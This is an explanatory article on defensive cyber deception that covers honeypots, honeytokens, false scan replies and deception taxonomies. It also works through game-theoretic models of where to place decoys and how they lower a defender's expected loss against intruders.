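# Deception as a defence: misleading attackers so that they choose worse targets

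## What defensive deception is and how it differs from hardening

Defensive deception means deliberately giving an attacker a misleading picture of the target. On a computer network, it usually involves fake servers, fake files and passwords, and real machines that return false details when probed. Military commanders used the same idea long before computers, with dummy forts, feigned retreats and false campfires. Deception differs from hardening, which makes a real target more difficult to attack, for example by patching its software or restricting who can log in. Because a defender can do both, the value of deception depends on how much it adds to a reasonably well-hardened network and how much of that benefit remains once attackers expect it.

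### What an intruder learns from a scan

Suppose an employee opens a phishing email, and this gives an intruder control of one computer inside the company. Security engineers call this a foothold. The intruder seldom wants that computer itself, so he has to find out what else is on the network, which is called reconnaissance, and choose where to go next.

Landsborough, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Cyber Deception for Defense*, built a small test network around this situation, with two Windows 7 office machines and a database server. Their scripted attacker starts from the foothold with a list of Windows machines that may be vulnerable. It picks two and scans them to check that the service it plans to exploit is running. After breaking into one, it finds the database server's address and password there, scans the server, and copies out about five gigabytes of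 data. A false answer to either scan could steer the script to the wrong machine or stop it.

In a scan, a program (Nmap is the best known) sends the target a batch of small requests to open connections on its numbered ports. The machine accepts a request if a program is listening on that port and refuses if none is. No reply usually means that a firewall has dropped the request. Many services then return a banner, a line of text with the program's name and version. Operating systems also format their network packets slightly differently, so a scanner can often tell Windows from Linux without a banner. Engineers call identifying a system from such small details fingerprinting. Once the attacker has a name and version, they look up published flaws and pick the machine that seems easiest or most rewarding to attack.

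The defender controls the equipment that sends all of those replies. He can alter a reply, suppress it, or add replies from machines that do not exist, though few defenders do. Landsborough and colleagues point out that ordinary systems report their true state to anyone who asks, and that networks change so little that an attacker can save what he has learned and use it later. Deception exploits the fact that the attacker starts out knowing very little about the network, while its owner knows it fairly well.

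Scanning is only part of reconnaissance, though. Roy, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling*, distinguish active methods, in which the attacker sends something and interprets the response, from passive ones, in which the attacker listens to existing traffic. A false banner may not fool a patient listener if the server still exchanges ordinary database traffic with its users. Roy and colleagues also criticise most mathematical models for treating reconnaissance as a single step that always reveals certain facts. Real attackers collect observations over time, some of them contradictory, and revise their beliefs as they go.

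Some of those beliefs are easier to manipulate than others. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, describe a formal model that separates attributes a defender can manipulate directly from attributes the attacker derives from other beliefs. For example, a defender can directly change which operating system a machine appears to run. But the attacker derives the belief that the machine is worth attacking, so the defender can influence it only through the evidence the attacker sees.

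### Hardening, secrecy and deception on one server

Take the database server again, and suppose it runs an old file-transfer program with a known flaw.

Hardening lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. For example, an administrator patches a vulnerable program or removes it, and the exploit then fails even if the attacker knows exactly what the server is.

Secrecy leaves the flaw in place but hides it from the attacker. The administrator sets the server to ignore every request that does not come from an approved machine, so the attacker's scan returns nothing. He may still try to get the information indirectly. MITRE's *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary from a US non-profit research organisation, calls this kind of measure denial.

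Deception changes what the attacker believes. For example, a server can answer a scan with the banner of a program it is not running. The attacker then wrongly believes he knows what the server runs, and may pass over it or spend hours on an exploit for software that is not installed.

The border between secrecy and deception is not sharp. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) adopts a definition under which deception includes both intentionally causing a false belief and intentionally preventing a true one. Under that definition, the server's silence is already deception. Even if only causing a false belief counts, the silence is deception when the attacker takes it to mean that the address is unused. A defence is best classed as secrecy if the attacker knows he lacks the answer, and as deception if he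 wrongly thinks he has it.

The difference from hardening is easier to state exactly. A defender's expected loss is the average harm, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a set of possible targets it is the sum, over all of them, of

(chance that the attacker goes for this target) × (chance that the attack succeeds) × (harm if it does).

Hardening lowers the middle term, while deception mainly changes the first by moving attacks away from targets where they are likely to succeed and do harm, and towards targets where they are not. An attack on a fake server adds nothing to the sum, because the server holds nothing of value. Deception can also lower the middle term, when the attacker picks the right machine but uses the wrong tool against it. Neither effect is guaranteed, since misleading an attacker can also lead them to a choice that is worse for the defender. Mathematical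 models are needed to show when disguising real systems lowers expected loss.

Deception's weakness compared with hardening is that it leaves the flaw in place. An attacker who distrusts the banner and tries the old exploit anyway will get in, whereas a patch works whatever he believes. But a defender can only patch flaws he knows about, on systems that still receive patches. MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022) suggests using decoys to draw attackers away from old systems that can no longer be updated.

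Moving target defence is a related technique in which the defender keeps changing the real system, for instance by reassigning network addresses or shuffling where a program's components sit in memory, so that an attacker's earlier reconnaissance goes out of date. Deception instead changes how the system appears. Roy and colleagues distinguish the two along these lines, whereas Pawlick and colleagues count moving target defence as one of six types of deception. The distinction matters when measuring results, because a server that has moved can't be reached at its old address, even by an attacker who distrusts everything he sees.

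### Hiding the real and showing the false

Bell and Whaley (1982) collected ruses from war, conjuring, sport and animal life in *Cheating* and argued that there are only six kinds, three that hide something real and three that show something false. Most writing on deception borrows these categories, and Pappa and Dirie (2025) still use them as the starting point for designing deceptions on computer networks.

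The first form of hiding is masking, in which the real thing blends into its background unnoticed. Bell and Whaley tell of a Soviet submarine that travelled from Murmansk to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose engine noise covered its own. A network equivalent is the silent server that looks like an unused address. In repackaging, the observer sees the thing but takes it for something else, such as a warship that looks like a small freighter. A defender can repackage a database server by making it answer scans as an office printer would. In dazzling, the observer already knows the thing is there, and the defender can only confuse him about the details. In 1944 the Germans were bound to notice from the radio traffic that General Patton's Third Army was moving north to relieve Bastogne, so Patton's planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real. A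 network owner does much the same when he surrounds his servers with dozens of fake ones.

Showing takes three forms. Mimicking copies features of something that exists. Outside Liège in 1914, a German force of about 20,000 men wore the badges of five different corps and passed for 150,000. A fake file server with the same open ports and banners as the company's real one also mimics. Inventing produces something with no original, such as a rubber tank, the dead "officer" whom British intelligence supplied with false papers and let drift ashore in Spain, or an account for an employee who never existed. Decoying offers a false alternative to an opponent who knows that some action is coming, as when a quarterback looks left and runs right. On a network, an intruder already hunting for the customer database might find a saved connection to a "backup" copy that appears less well guarded.

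Two of these words have a different sense in computer security. Researchers there usually use "masking" to mean making a system look like a different kind of system to anyone who scans it, which Bell and Whaley would call repackaging. A "decoy" is any fake asset that a defender places so that an attacker will notice it, spend effort on it or reveal himself by touching it. Most decoys do not perform decoying in Bell and Whaley's sense. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues class the decoys on their test network as a mixture of dazzling, mimicking and inventing.

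Across the six kinds, MITRE distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity from deception that misleads. Patton's five armies increased ambiguity, which leaves the target unsure which of several possibilities is true. The dead officer is an example of misleading, where the target becomes confident of a wrong possibility. Misleading is harder because it takes a series of false signals that all point the same way. It also seems more fragile. An attacker who learns that some servers on a network are fake is harder to convince about any one of them, but he still does not know which ones are fake.

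### How the main devices work

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no legitimate use. The simplest kind, a low-interaction honeypot, imitates only the outside of a machine. A small program takes an unused network address, accepts connections on a few ports and returns plausible banners. An attacker who scans the network sees what looks like another server. If he launches an exploit against it, the exploit fails because there is no vulnerable program behind the banner, and the honeypot records the time, what he sent and the machine he sent it from. Large numbers of these honeypots can be set up quickly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues describe an experiment that added 50 such decoys to a network of 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. A failed exploit does not necessarily reveal the decoy, since exploits against real machines also fail for ordinary reasons, such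 as a typing error or a mistaken report from a vulnerability scanner.

In a high-interaction honeypot the attacker can succeed. It is a complete computer with a working operating system, and he can log in, look around and upload his tools while the defender records everything. The effort rises accordingly. According to Landsborough and colleagues, it takes about as much work to configure as a true server, and sometimes more. The machine also needs contents. MITRE uses the term pocket litter for the documents, accounts and browser histories that make a computer look as if somebody works on it. Even the surroundings matter, because many samples of ransomware will not run unless the network has a domain controller, the server that manages accounts in a Windows network. And since the intruder really does control the machine, the defender has to isolate it from everything he cares about. (Usage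 varies here. MITRE defines honeypots as typically low-interaction, while Landsborough and colleagues use the word for the elaborate machines and call the shallow ones decoys.)

Honeytokens do without the fake machine. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a file, record, password or access key, whose use reveals an intruder. Take a fake access key for a cloud service:

1. The defender creates a key that looks valid but opens nothing, and sets an alarm on it.
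2. He leaves it where an intruder would search for secrets, for example in a configuration file on a developer's laptop.
3. The intruder copies the key and tries to log in with it, perhaps days later and from another country.
4. The cloud service refuses him and logs the attempt, and the defender receives an alert.

If the defender plants a different key on every laptop, the alert also shows which laptop the intruder searched. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a practitioner's guide, includes cloud keys, fake administration pages and false entries in configuration files among its current examples. Decoy files work similarly, but the alarm goes off when someone opens or copies the file. MITRE describes a hypothetical company that fears theft by an employee and places folders of invented research results on the chief executive's private document site.

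A token that nobody finds is useless, so defenders also leave pointers to their decoys. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, calls these pointers breadcrumbs in the advice on decoys for smaller organisations that it published in September 2026. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) gives the examples of a saved connection and a passing mention in a document.

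False scan replies protect real machines directly. Software on the server, or on a network device in front of it, intercepts the scanner's requests and rewrites the answers, so that a Linux machine appears to run Windows or a closed port appears open. Legitimate users already know which service they want and how to reach it, so in principle they notice nothing. The replies must be consistent, because a careful attacker who sees a Windows banner with Linux's packet format will know that somebody has tampered with the answers. Defenders can also give false answers after the scan, once an intrusion detector has flagged a user as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues describe a scheme by Rowe in which the system then refuses requests with invented error messages, for instance that a file is "not transferable".

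The most elaborate device moves a suspected intruder to a copy of the network. Roy and colleagues describe a system by Shimanaka and colleagues that runs two identically configured networks, one operational and one deceptive. When the defender detects an intrusion, the control software redirects all the intruder's traffic to the deceptive network. The intruder sees the same addresses and settings as before, but any further damage affects only the copy. Because the protection starts at redirection, the defender must first detect the intruder by other means. The deceptive network must also contain false data, or the intruder can steal real data from it. If the detector mistakes an employee for an intruder, the employee's work will no longer reach the operational network.

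### Why a touch on a decoy is strong evidence

Most alarms on a network are hard to interpret because honest users do odd things. FDD (2021), a Washington research institute, gives an example with two accounts. One belongs to Smith, an authorised user. When defenders receive an alert about unusual activity on it, which may be one of dozens that day, they must decide whether to investigate and then whether the activity means anything. The other account is a decoy in the name of Jones, who does not exist, so any activity on it indicates a breach and defenders can respond at once.

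An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an intruder is active on one day in a thousand, and an alarm for unusual behaviour goes off on half the days when he is there and on one day in ten when he is not. When the alarm goes off, the chance that there is an intruder is about 0.5%. Now suppose the intruder touches a decoy on three in ten of the days when he is active, and an honest employee stumbles on it on one day in ten thousand. When someone touches the decoy, the chance that there is an intruder is about 75%. The decoy misses him more often than the alarm does, but its alerts are far more informative because almost nobody else sets it off.

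The argument holds only if innocent contact is rare. Curious employees sometimes open folders they have no reason to open, which MITRE says also warrants a conversation. Backup programs and the company's own security scanners touch everything unless someone configures them to skip the decoys. The inference fails on the open internet, where automated scanners probe every address all day and a touch shows only that the honeypot is online. A day without alerts is also weak evidence that no intruder is present. With the numbers above, it lowers the chance of an intruder only from 0.1% to 0.07%. MITRE warns that a long time may pass between placing a decoy and its first alert.

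### Deflection, delay and detection

A decoy can help a defender in several ways, and "deception worked" in a study could refer to any of them. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, which reproduces a standard security control, says decoys are used to detect, deflect and analyse attacks. MITRE notes that a lure may serve as a tripwire in one operation and a distraction from a more vulnerable machine in another.

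Deflection means drawing an attack away from a real target. It is measured by whether the real target escapes, or by how often attackers choose it compared with a network without deception. Delay means the attacker still reaches the target, but later, because he has scanned machines that do not exist or waited on a connection the defender has deliberately slowed. Delay is useful if the defender can use the time, for example to finish patching. Detection means the defender learns of the attack. It prevents harm only if someone responds before the damage is done.

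These effects can differ greatly in size on the same network. Suppose a network has 50 real machines and 50 decoys, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart tries five at random. His first attempt has an even chance of landing on a real machine, so the decoys deflect him only modestly. After five attempts, the chance that he has avoided every decoy is below 3%, so detection is nearly certain if the alarms work, but he is equally unlikely to have missed every real machine. Unless somebody acts on the alarm, or the real machines are hard enough to resist him, the decoys have mostly just delayed him.

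Delay and deflection can also be hard to tell apart in experimental results. Landsborough and colleagues tested delaying an attacker and denying access as separate goals, but they note that a long enough delay may amount to denial, and that a blocked attacker may come back and try again. An experiment that stops after a fixed number of hours can therefore count a slow attacker as a defeated one. Measuring time spent on decoys can mislead in the same way, because an intruder may lose three hours to a fake office machine, set off an alarm that nobody reads, and still copy the real database in the fourth hour.

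## Mathematical models: why hiding and faking lower expected loss

Deflection is the easiest of these effects to study mathematically because it depends only on which target the attacker picks. In *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) modelled it as a Cyber Deception Game, in which a defender chooses how his systems answer scans, and an attacker sees the answers and then chooses what to attack. Their main result is that false answers can lower the defender's expected loss even if the attacker knows the exact scheme, as long as the attacker cannot tell which machine is which.

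### The Cyber Deception Game

The defender owns a fixed set of systems. Each has a true configuration, which is everything about it that matters for security, such as its operating system, web server and files. The true configuration determines the system's value, meaning what an attacker gains on average by attacking it. Value therefore combines the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm if it does, which are two terms of the expected-loss formula. A well-patched server with important files can be worth less to an attacker than a poorly patched one with unimportant files. The value can be negative if an attack would probably fail or would yield only fake data.

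When the attacker scans a system, he sees only its observed configuration, or appearance, which the defender chooses within limits. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information*, point out that some disguises interfere with legitimate users' work and others slow the system down. The game therefore specifies which appearances each true configuration can take. Each disguise may also have a price, and the total must stay within a budget.

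The attacker then attacks one system. He can't distinguish systems that look the same, so all he can do is choose an appearance and pick at random among the systems that have it. His expected gain from an appearance is the average value of those systems:

(sum of the values of all systems with this appearance) ÷ (number of systems with this appearance)

The attacker chooses the appearance with the highest average value, and the defender tries to assign disguises that make this maximum as low as possible.

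This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it and responds. The defender goes first because his disguises are already in place when the attacker scans the network. The game is also zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Schlenker and colleagues let the defender choose only one fixed arrangement, with no random switching, because administrators rarely change their networks.

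The "powerful" attacker in their model knows every true configuration on the network, what each is worth, and how many systems of each kind are disguised with each appearance. He might have learned this from an insider or a leak. He is the worst case for the defender, because a less informed attacker can only choose the same appearance or a less damaging one. Any limit that a set of disguises puts on the loss against him therefore holds against every attacker.

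### Why masking replaces a maximum with an average

If every scan is accurate, the attacker picks the most valuable system and the defender loses that system's value. The expected loss is only the average value across the network if the defender can make all the systems look alike, because the attacker then has to pick at random.

No arrangement of disguises can do better than that. Suppose there are n systems with total value V, so that the average is V/n. The disguises split the systems into groups, one for each appearance. At least one group must have an average of V/n or more, because if every group's average were lower, the total would be less than V. An informed attacker will attack that group or a better one, so the loss is at least V/n. It equals V/n exactly when all the groups have the same average. This is always true when there is only one group, so giving every system the same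 appearance is optimal whenever it is possible.

Similar reasoning shows that masking can't backfire in this game if the attacker is informed. A group's average value is never higher than the highest value in the group, so the highest group average is never higher than the highest single value.

The defender's possible gain from masking depends on the gap between the maximum and average value of the machines. A network with one machine worth 100 and 99 worth nothing has a maximum of 100 and an average of 1, so perfect masking would cut the expected loss by 99%. If all the machines are equally valuable, masking achieves nothing. Masking does not change the average. To lower it, the defender has to harden real systems, which reduces the total value, or add decoys, which spread the same total over more machines.

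### A network with three systems

Schlenker and colleagues illustrate the game with three systems, here called the payroll server (worth 10), the test machine (worth 0) and the file server (worth 6). Each system can look like either A, a Linux machine running the web server Tomcat, or B, a Windows machine running Tomcat, subject to some limits. The payroll server can only look like A, the file server can only look like B, and the test machine can look like either. The disguises cost nothing.

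If scans are truthful, the attacker chooses the payroll server and the loss is 10. The expected loss can't fall below the average of the three values, (10 + 0 + 6) ÷ 3 = 5.33, and the defender can't reach that minimum because no single appearance fits all three systems. His only decision is what to do with the test machine.

If the defender makes the test machine look like B, the payroll server is the only machine with appearance A. The informed attacker knows this and attacks it, so the loss is still 10. If the defender makes the test machine look like A, an attacker who chooses A is equally likely to hit the payroll server or the worthless test machine, for an average of 5. The file server is then the only machine with appearance B and is worth a certain 6, so the attacker chooses it and the loss falls from 10 to 6.

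The last four rows below show the effect of decoys and hardening on this network, calculated with the same rule. These figures are new calculations, not results from Schlenker and colleagues' paper. They assume that decoys are worthless and can take either appearance, and that an attack on the hardened payroll server yields nothing.

| Defence | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | Expected loss |
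|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful scans | (no shared appearances) | (no shared appearances) | 10 |
| Test machine looks like B | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Test machine looks like A | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Test machine looks like A, one decoy looks like B | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Test machine and one decoy look like A, another decoy looks like B | 3.33 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Payroll server hardened, truthful scans | (no shared appearances) | (no shared appearances) | 6 |
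| Payroll server hardened, test machine looks like B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Hardening alone or masking alone reduces the loss to 6, and combining them reduces it to 3. Before hardening, the test machine's best disguise is the one that hides the payroll server. After hardening, the file server is the most valuable target, so the test machine should switch to B.

Deception does not always add this much. Suppose hardening only halves the payroll server's value, to 5. The loss with truthful scans is then 6, from the file server, and the best masking lowers it only to 5. Confusing the two valuable systems gains little because hardening has made them close in value. Masking can also make hardening a system more useful. With truthful scans, hardening the file server to 0 does not change the loss, since the attacker would choose the payroll server anyway. With masking, the same hardening lowers the loss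 from 6 to 5.

### Betting on a naive attacker

A naive attacker takes appearances at face value. In Schlenker and colleagues' version, he ranks appearances in a fixed order, whatever the defender hides behind them. For instance, he might have a good exploit for Windows and so always attack B.

If the defender is sure that the attacker is naive, he should make the test machine look like B. The attacker then has an even chance of wasting his attack on it, and the expected loss is 3. But if the attacker turns out to be informed, he will choose A, which only the payroll server looks like, and the loss is 10. If the defender makes the test machine look like A instead, the expected loss is 6 in both cases. Choosing B over A therefore lowers the expected loss by 3 if the attacker is naive and raises it by 4 if he is informed, so B is better only if the chance that he is naive is above 4/7, or about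 57%.

Schlenker and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated networks with randomly drawn values. Disguises designed for naive attackers did much worse than the safe ones against informed attackers, except on the smallest networks. The safe disguises lost much of the possible benefit when the attacker was naive.

The expected loss falls for two different reasons. It falls from 10 to 6 because the defender has removed the information the attacker would need to pick the right machine. This doesn't require the attacker to believe anything false. He knows that one of the two machines with appearance A is worthless, and he estimates his chances correctly. The further fall from 6 to 3 depends on his false belief that B is the better choice. If the whole scheme leaks, the defender keeps the first gain but loses the second, which can even turn into a loss, as the example shows. Masking against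 an informed attacker is closer to secrecy than to deception because he knows what information he lacks, even though the defender uses false replies to achieve it.

Assuming a fully informed attacker may be too pessimistic. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) uses a version of the game in which the attacker can't observe the scheme, because the scheme is what the defender wants to hide. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers both an attacker who knows the defender's strategy perfectly and one left "blind" by disrupted reconnaissance. A defender who can't tell which kind he faces can at least rely on the figure for the informed case.

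### Delay and detection among identical decoys

The game ends after one attack, but deception also matters if the attacker keeps trying. In an example from Schlenker and colleagues, a network has one machine running the web server NGINX and two running Tomcat, and the attacker's exploit works only on NGINX. With truthful scans, he needs one attempt. If the defender hides which web server each machine runs, the attacker needs two attempts on average and may need three. Each failure takes time and may give him away.

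Decoys increase both effects. Suppose one real target stands among d decoys that look identical to it, and the attacker tries the machines in random order. The real target is equally likely to be in any of the d + 1 positions, so the chance that he reaches it before touching a decoy is 1/(d + 1). On average he tries d/2 decoys before he finds it. With nine decoys, he has a 10% chance of avoiding all of them and touches 4.5 on average. If each decoy takes him two hours, the average delay is nine hours.

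Now let r be the chance that the defender stops the attacker in time once he has touched a decoy. The attacker reaches the real target with probability

1/(d + 1) + (1 − r) × d/(d + 1)

With nine decoys, the attacker's chance of success is 10% if the defender always responds in time, 55% if he does so half the time, and 100% if nobody reads the alarms. Adding more decoys soon helps very little. If the defender responds in time half the time, going from nine decoys to 99 lowers the attacker's chance only from 55% to 50.5%. Keeping nine decoys and raising the response rate r to 0.9 lowers it to 19%.

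Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed storing several false passwords alongside the real one for every account. A thief who steals the password file and cracks it finds all of them and can't tell which is real. If he tries to log in with a false one, a separate server that records which password is real raises an alarm. With 19 false passwords per account, a random guess is right 5% of the time. The scheme works even if the thief has read the paper, as long as the false passwords look like something the user might have chosen.

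### Is this security through obscurity?

Many security engineers distrust defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance. They usually cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system", a maxim that *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) traces through modern cryptography. The principle is popularly known as "no security through obscurity". False scan replies seem to violate it because they look like a trick that stops working once attackers hear about it.

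The result for informed attackers answers a large part of this objection. The attacker in the three-system example knows the system, including which disguises the defender uses and how many machines wear each, and the loss still falls from 10 to 6. He lacks only the knowledge of which machine has which appearance, which is roughly equivalent to the key in a cipher. Almeshekah, Spafford and Atallah (2013), in *Improving Security using Deception*, argue that security experts have misread Kerckhoffs as condemning all concealment. They hold that misdirection gives the defender an advantage so long as security does not materially depend on it, and that it should not be the primary defence.

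Masking gives weaker protection than a cipher key, though: it improves the defender's odds but doesn't keep a determined attacker out. A modern cipher has so many possible keys that guessing is hopeless, and its users can replace a key as soon as they suspect a leak. In the example, the attacker can find the payroll server by guessing between two machines, and once he has attacked either of them he knows what both are.

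A second argument against obscurity applies whether or not the attacker finds out. Hidden designs get less scrutiny from honest researchers, so their flaws stay unrepaired for longer. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) model this as a game in which hackers choose whether to examine an open system or a closed one that takes more effort to study. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, and criminals exploit them. Criminals usually stand to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to make the extra effort to study the closed system. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

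This is a good reason for a software company to publish its designs, but it applies less to false banners inside a private network. Outside researchers seldom examine a company's internal servers, and the company can run open-source programs behind whatever banner it likes. Park and Park also mention that owners may neglect flaws they think nobody can see, and this worry does apply to false banners. The Cyber Deception Game leaves it out because the model treats the value of each system as fixed. If the administrator in the example trusted his disguises and neglected the file server until it was worth 10 to an attacker, the loss would be back at 10 and masking would have gained him nothing.

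Pavlovic goes further and questions the asymmetry behind the objection. Designers normally assume that an attacker can probe the system as much as he likes while the defender learns nothing about him. Pavlovic proposes treating security as a game of incomplete information, in which each side tries to learn about the other. The defender has to guard every way in, since an attacker outside needs only one. Once inside, however, the attacker has to conceal every sign of his presence, because the defender needs only one to detect him, and decoys are an easy way to create more of these signs.

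### Why the best disguise is hard to compute

If one appearance fits every system, the defender can use it for all of them. Otherwise he has to divide the systems into groups whose averages are as close together as possible. Schlenker and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

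The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums, which is already known to be hard. For the numbers 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, the corresponding network has six systems with those values that can look like either A or B. It also has two systems worth −5 each, one that can only look like A and one that can only look like B. The total value is zero, so the expected loss cannot be below zero. The defender can reach zero only if the systems that look like A and those that look like B each have an average value of zero, which requires the positive numbers in each group to add up to 5. This is possible here, with 3 and 2 in one group and the rest in the other. A program that always found the best disguises quickly would therefore also solve the number problem quickly.

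The naive attacker is easier to plan for. Schlenker and colleagues give a fast exact method for the case where the defender has no spending limit. With a budget, the problem becomes NP-hard again, because the defender has to decide which disguises are worth paying for.

The problem is hard in the worst case, but this mattered little on the small networks they simulated. Their shortcut takes the systems in random order and gives each one the appearance that keeps the highest average as low as possible. It repeats this for 1,000 random orders and keeps the best result. It finished in under a second, while the running time of the exact method grew exponentially with the number of appearances. The shortcut found the true optimum in 142 of 150 networks with ten systems and in 96 of 150 with twenty. Even in the hardest of these settings, the loss was on average only about 3% above the optimum.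 A real defender would probably lose more than that by misjudging the value of his systems.

### Where to put honeypots

Related models are used to work out where a defender should place a limited number of honeypots. Most use an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take from his foothold to a valuable machine. Unlike the Cyber Deception Game, they usually let the defender randomise, so an attacker may know the probability of each placement but not which one the defender chose.

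*Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) applied such a model to the network of a fictional television company, adapted from a Swedish military cybersecurity exercise. The attacker wants the studio computer, which is worth 1,000 to both sides, and loses 200 if he touches a honeypot. A fake studio computer costs the defender 130, and any other fake costs 30. If the defender uses two honeypots, the best plan is to make both of them fake studio computers, despite the higher cost.

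The network may have an attractive machine called adtv, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand whether it does. With three honeypots, the defender's best policy is often to add a fake adtv to networks without a real one. An attacker who sees exactly one adtv therefore calculates that it is a honeypot with probability 65% and attacks something else, even when the machine is real. If he sees two, he attacks one of them, accepting an even chance of hitting the fake. So the honeypots that the defender would have placed on other networks protect a real adtv that appears alone. This only works on an attacker who knows the defender's policy and reasons carefully about it.

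Durkota and colleagues also asked 45 people, including security professionals and university researchers, to play a simplified version in which honeypots were free. Against an attacker who responds perfectly, the computed strategy lost 207 on average, the average human placement lost 262 and random placement lost 317. Against the average human attacker, the order reversed: the computed strategy lost 189, the human placement 164 and random placement 162. A strategy designed to exploit the human attackers lost only 111 against them but 302 against the perfect attacker, which is the same trade-off as in the bet on a naive attacker. Durkota and colleagues suggest starting with the human-style placement and moving to the computed one as attackers learn.

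How well honeypots work depends largely on whether the attacker can recognise them. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) studies where to place honeypots in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Its simple attacker picks at random one of the shortest routes to the administrator's account and fails if he runs into a honeypot, while its competent attacker can detect every honeypot on the map. Finding the best placement is NP-hard even against the simple attacker.

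*Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) extends deception beyond the computer network, to a military network that controls unmanned ground vehicles. A decoy server might look suspicious if no vehicle seems to be attached to it, so the defender pairs it with a fake vehicle or sensor, and likewise pairs physical decoys with cyber ones. Both decoys and attacks have costs, and the two sides' goals are not strictly opposed. The eight possible targets are published vulnerabilities, valued by their public severity scores. With the newer version of those scores, the defender gets −49 points from the best randomised placement, −87 from spreading decoys evenly and −102 from putting all the deception in one place. Pairing the decoys also did better than using only cyber or only physical ones.

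The same model shows roughly how hardening and deception combine. Sayed and colleagues removed one vulnerability at a time, as if the defender had fixed it, and recomputed the best deception. Fixing any one of the three most dangerous vulnerabilities improved the result from −49 to between −26 and −29, while fixing any of the other five made no difference, because the attacker wasn't going to use them. With the older version of the severity scores, however, the best single fix improved the result only from −52 to −46. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some patches matter much more than others, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the scoring formula.

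Results like these can also be too optimistic because the usual solution method assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between several targets will pick the one that hurts the defender least. This assumption is harmless in a zero-sum game, where targets of equal value to the attacker harm the defender equally, but not when the two sides value things differently. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) extended the military network to 16 nodes, including backup servers and other duplicates, and found many such ties. With the older scores, the standard method predicted −63 for the defender, but the result was about −80 against attackers who split their choices among the tied targets. With the newer scores, the gap was only half a point.

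Rahman and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker who usually prefers better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. The resulting placements beat the standard ones in all 144 comparisons, which used different assumptions about how error-prone the attacker was. In the newer-score version of the 16-node game, the improvement was at most half a point. The placements also did slightly worse against attackers who usually or always took the single best target.

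Computation is a bigger obstacle for honeypot placement than for masking. On networks whose machines come and go, the defender has to solve the problem again after every change, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of honeypots. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, trained small language models to predict good placements directly. On networks of 8 to 25 nodes, they scored each placement by how far it fell short of the optimum against a perfect attacker, so lower scores are better. Placing honeypots on the most central links scored 636 and spreading them evenly scored 480, since a perfect attacker goes around a predictable defence. The best trained model scored 217. None of the language models without this training, including commercial ones, did better than spreading honeypots evenly. A defender without a solver would therefore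 do better to randomise than to guard the obvious routes.

### Assumptions that matter

The three-system example relies on the defender knowing what each system is worth to the attacker. Thakoor and colleagues note that this is often unrealistic, since a thief may want money while the defender worries most about national security. They extend the game to cover different and uncertain values, and find that making every system look the same is then no longer always best.

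Another convenient assumption is that decoys are free. Suppose each decoy in the example costs 1 unit to set up and run. Masking without decoys still gives an expected loss of 6. One decoy lowers the expected loss to 5 but adds 1 in costs, so the total is again 6. Two decoys bring the total down to 5.33, and a third brings it back up to 6. A defender who tried one decoy and saw no net benefit would wrongly conclude that decoys were not worth buying, and one who kept adding them would soon waste money.

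Finally, the game allows only one attack. The three systems are worth 16 in total, and masking does not change that. An attacker with time for three attacks will take all 16 whatever the scans show, unless an attempt sets off an alarm and somebody stops him.

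## Mathematical models: attackers who suspect deception, and when honesty protects better

In the Cyber Deception Game, an informed attacker knows how many machines of each kind have each appearance. Real intruders rarely have this information. They suspect that some of what they see is fake and have to judge how likely that is for each machine. Economists study such situations with signalling games, in which one player knows a fact and sends a message about it that may be false, and the other player decides how to respond.

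### Signals, beliefs and equilibria

On a network with decoys, each host is either real or fake. The defender knows which, and chooses what the host shows to a scanner. The attacker knows roughly what share of the hosts are decoys. He sees the signal, revises his estimate for that host, and then attacks it or leaves it alone. A rational attacker revises with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a host is a decoy as

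(share of all hosts that are decoys with this signal) ÷ (share of all hosts with this signal)

Suppose half the hosts on a network are decoys, and every decoy looks freshly installed but only 40% of the real servers do. New-looking decoys then make up 50% of the network and new-looking real servers 20%, so a new-looking host is a decoy with probability 50 ÷ 70, or 71%. A host that shows years of use is certainly real.

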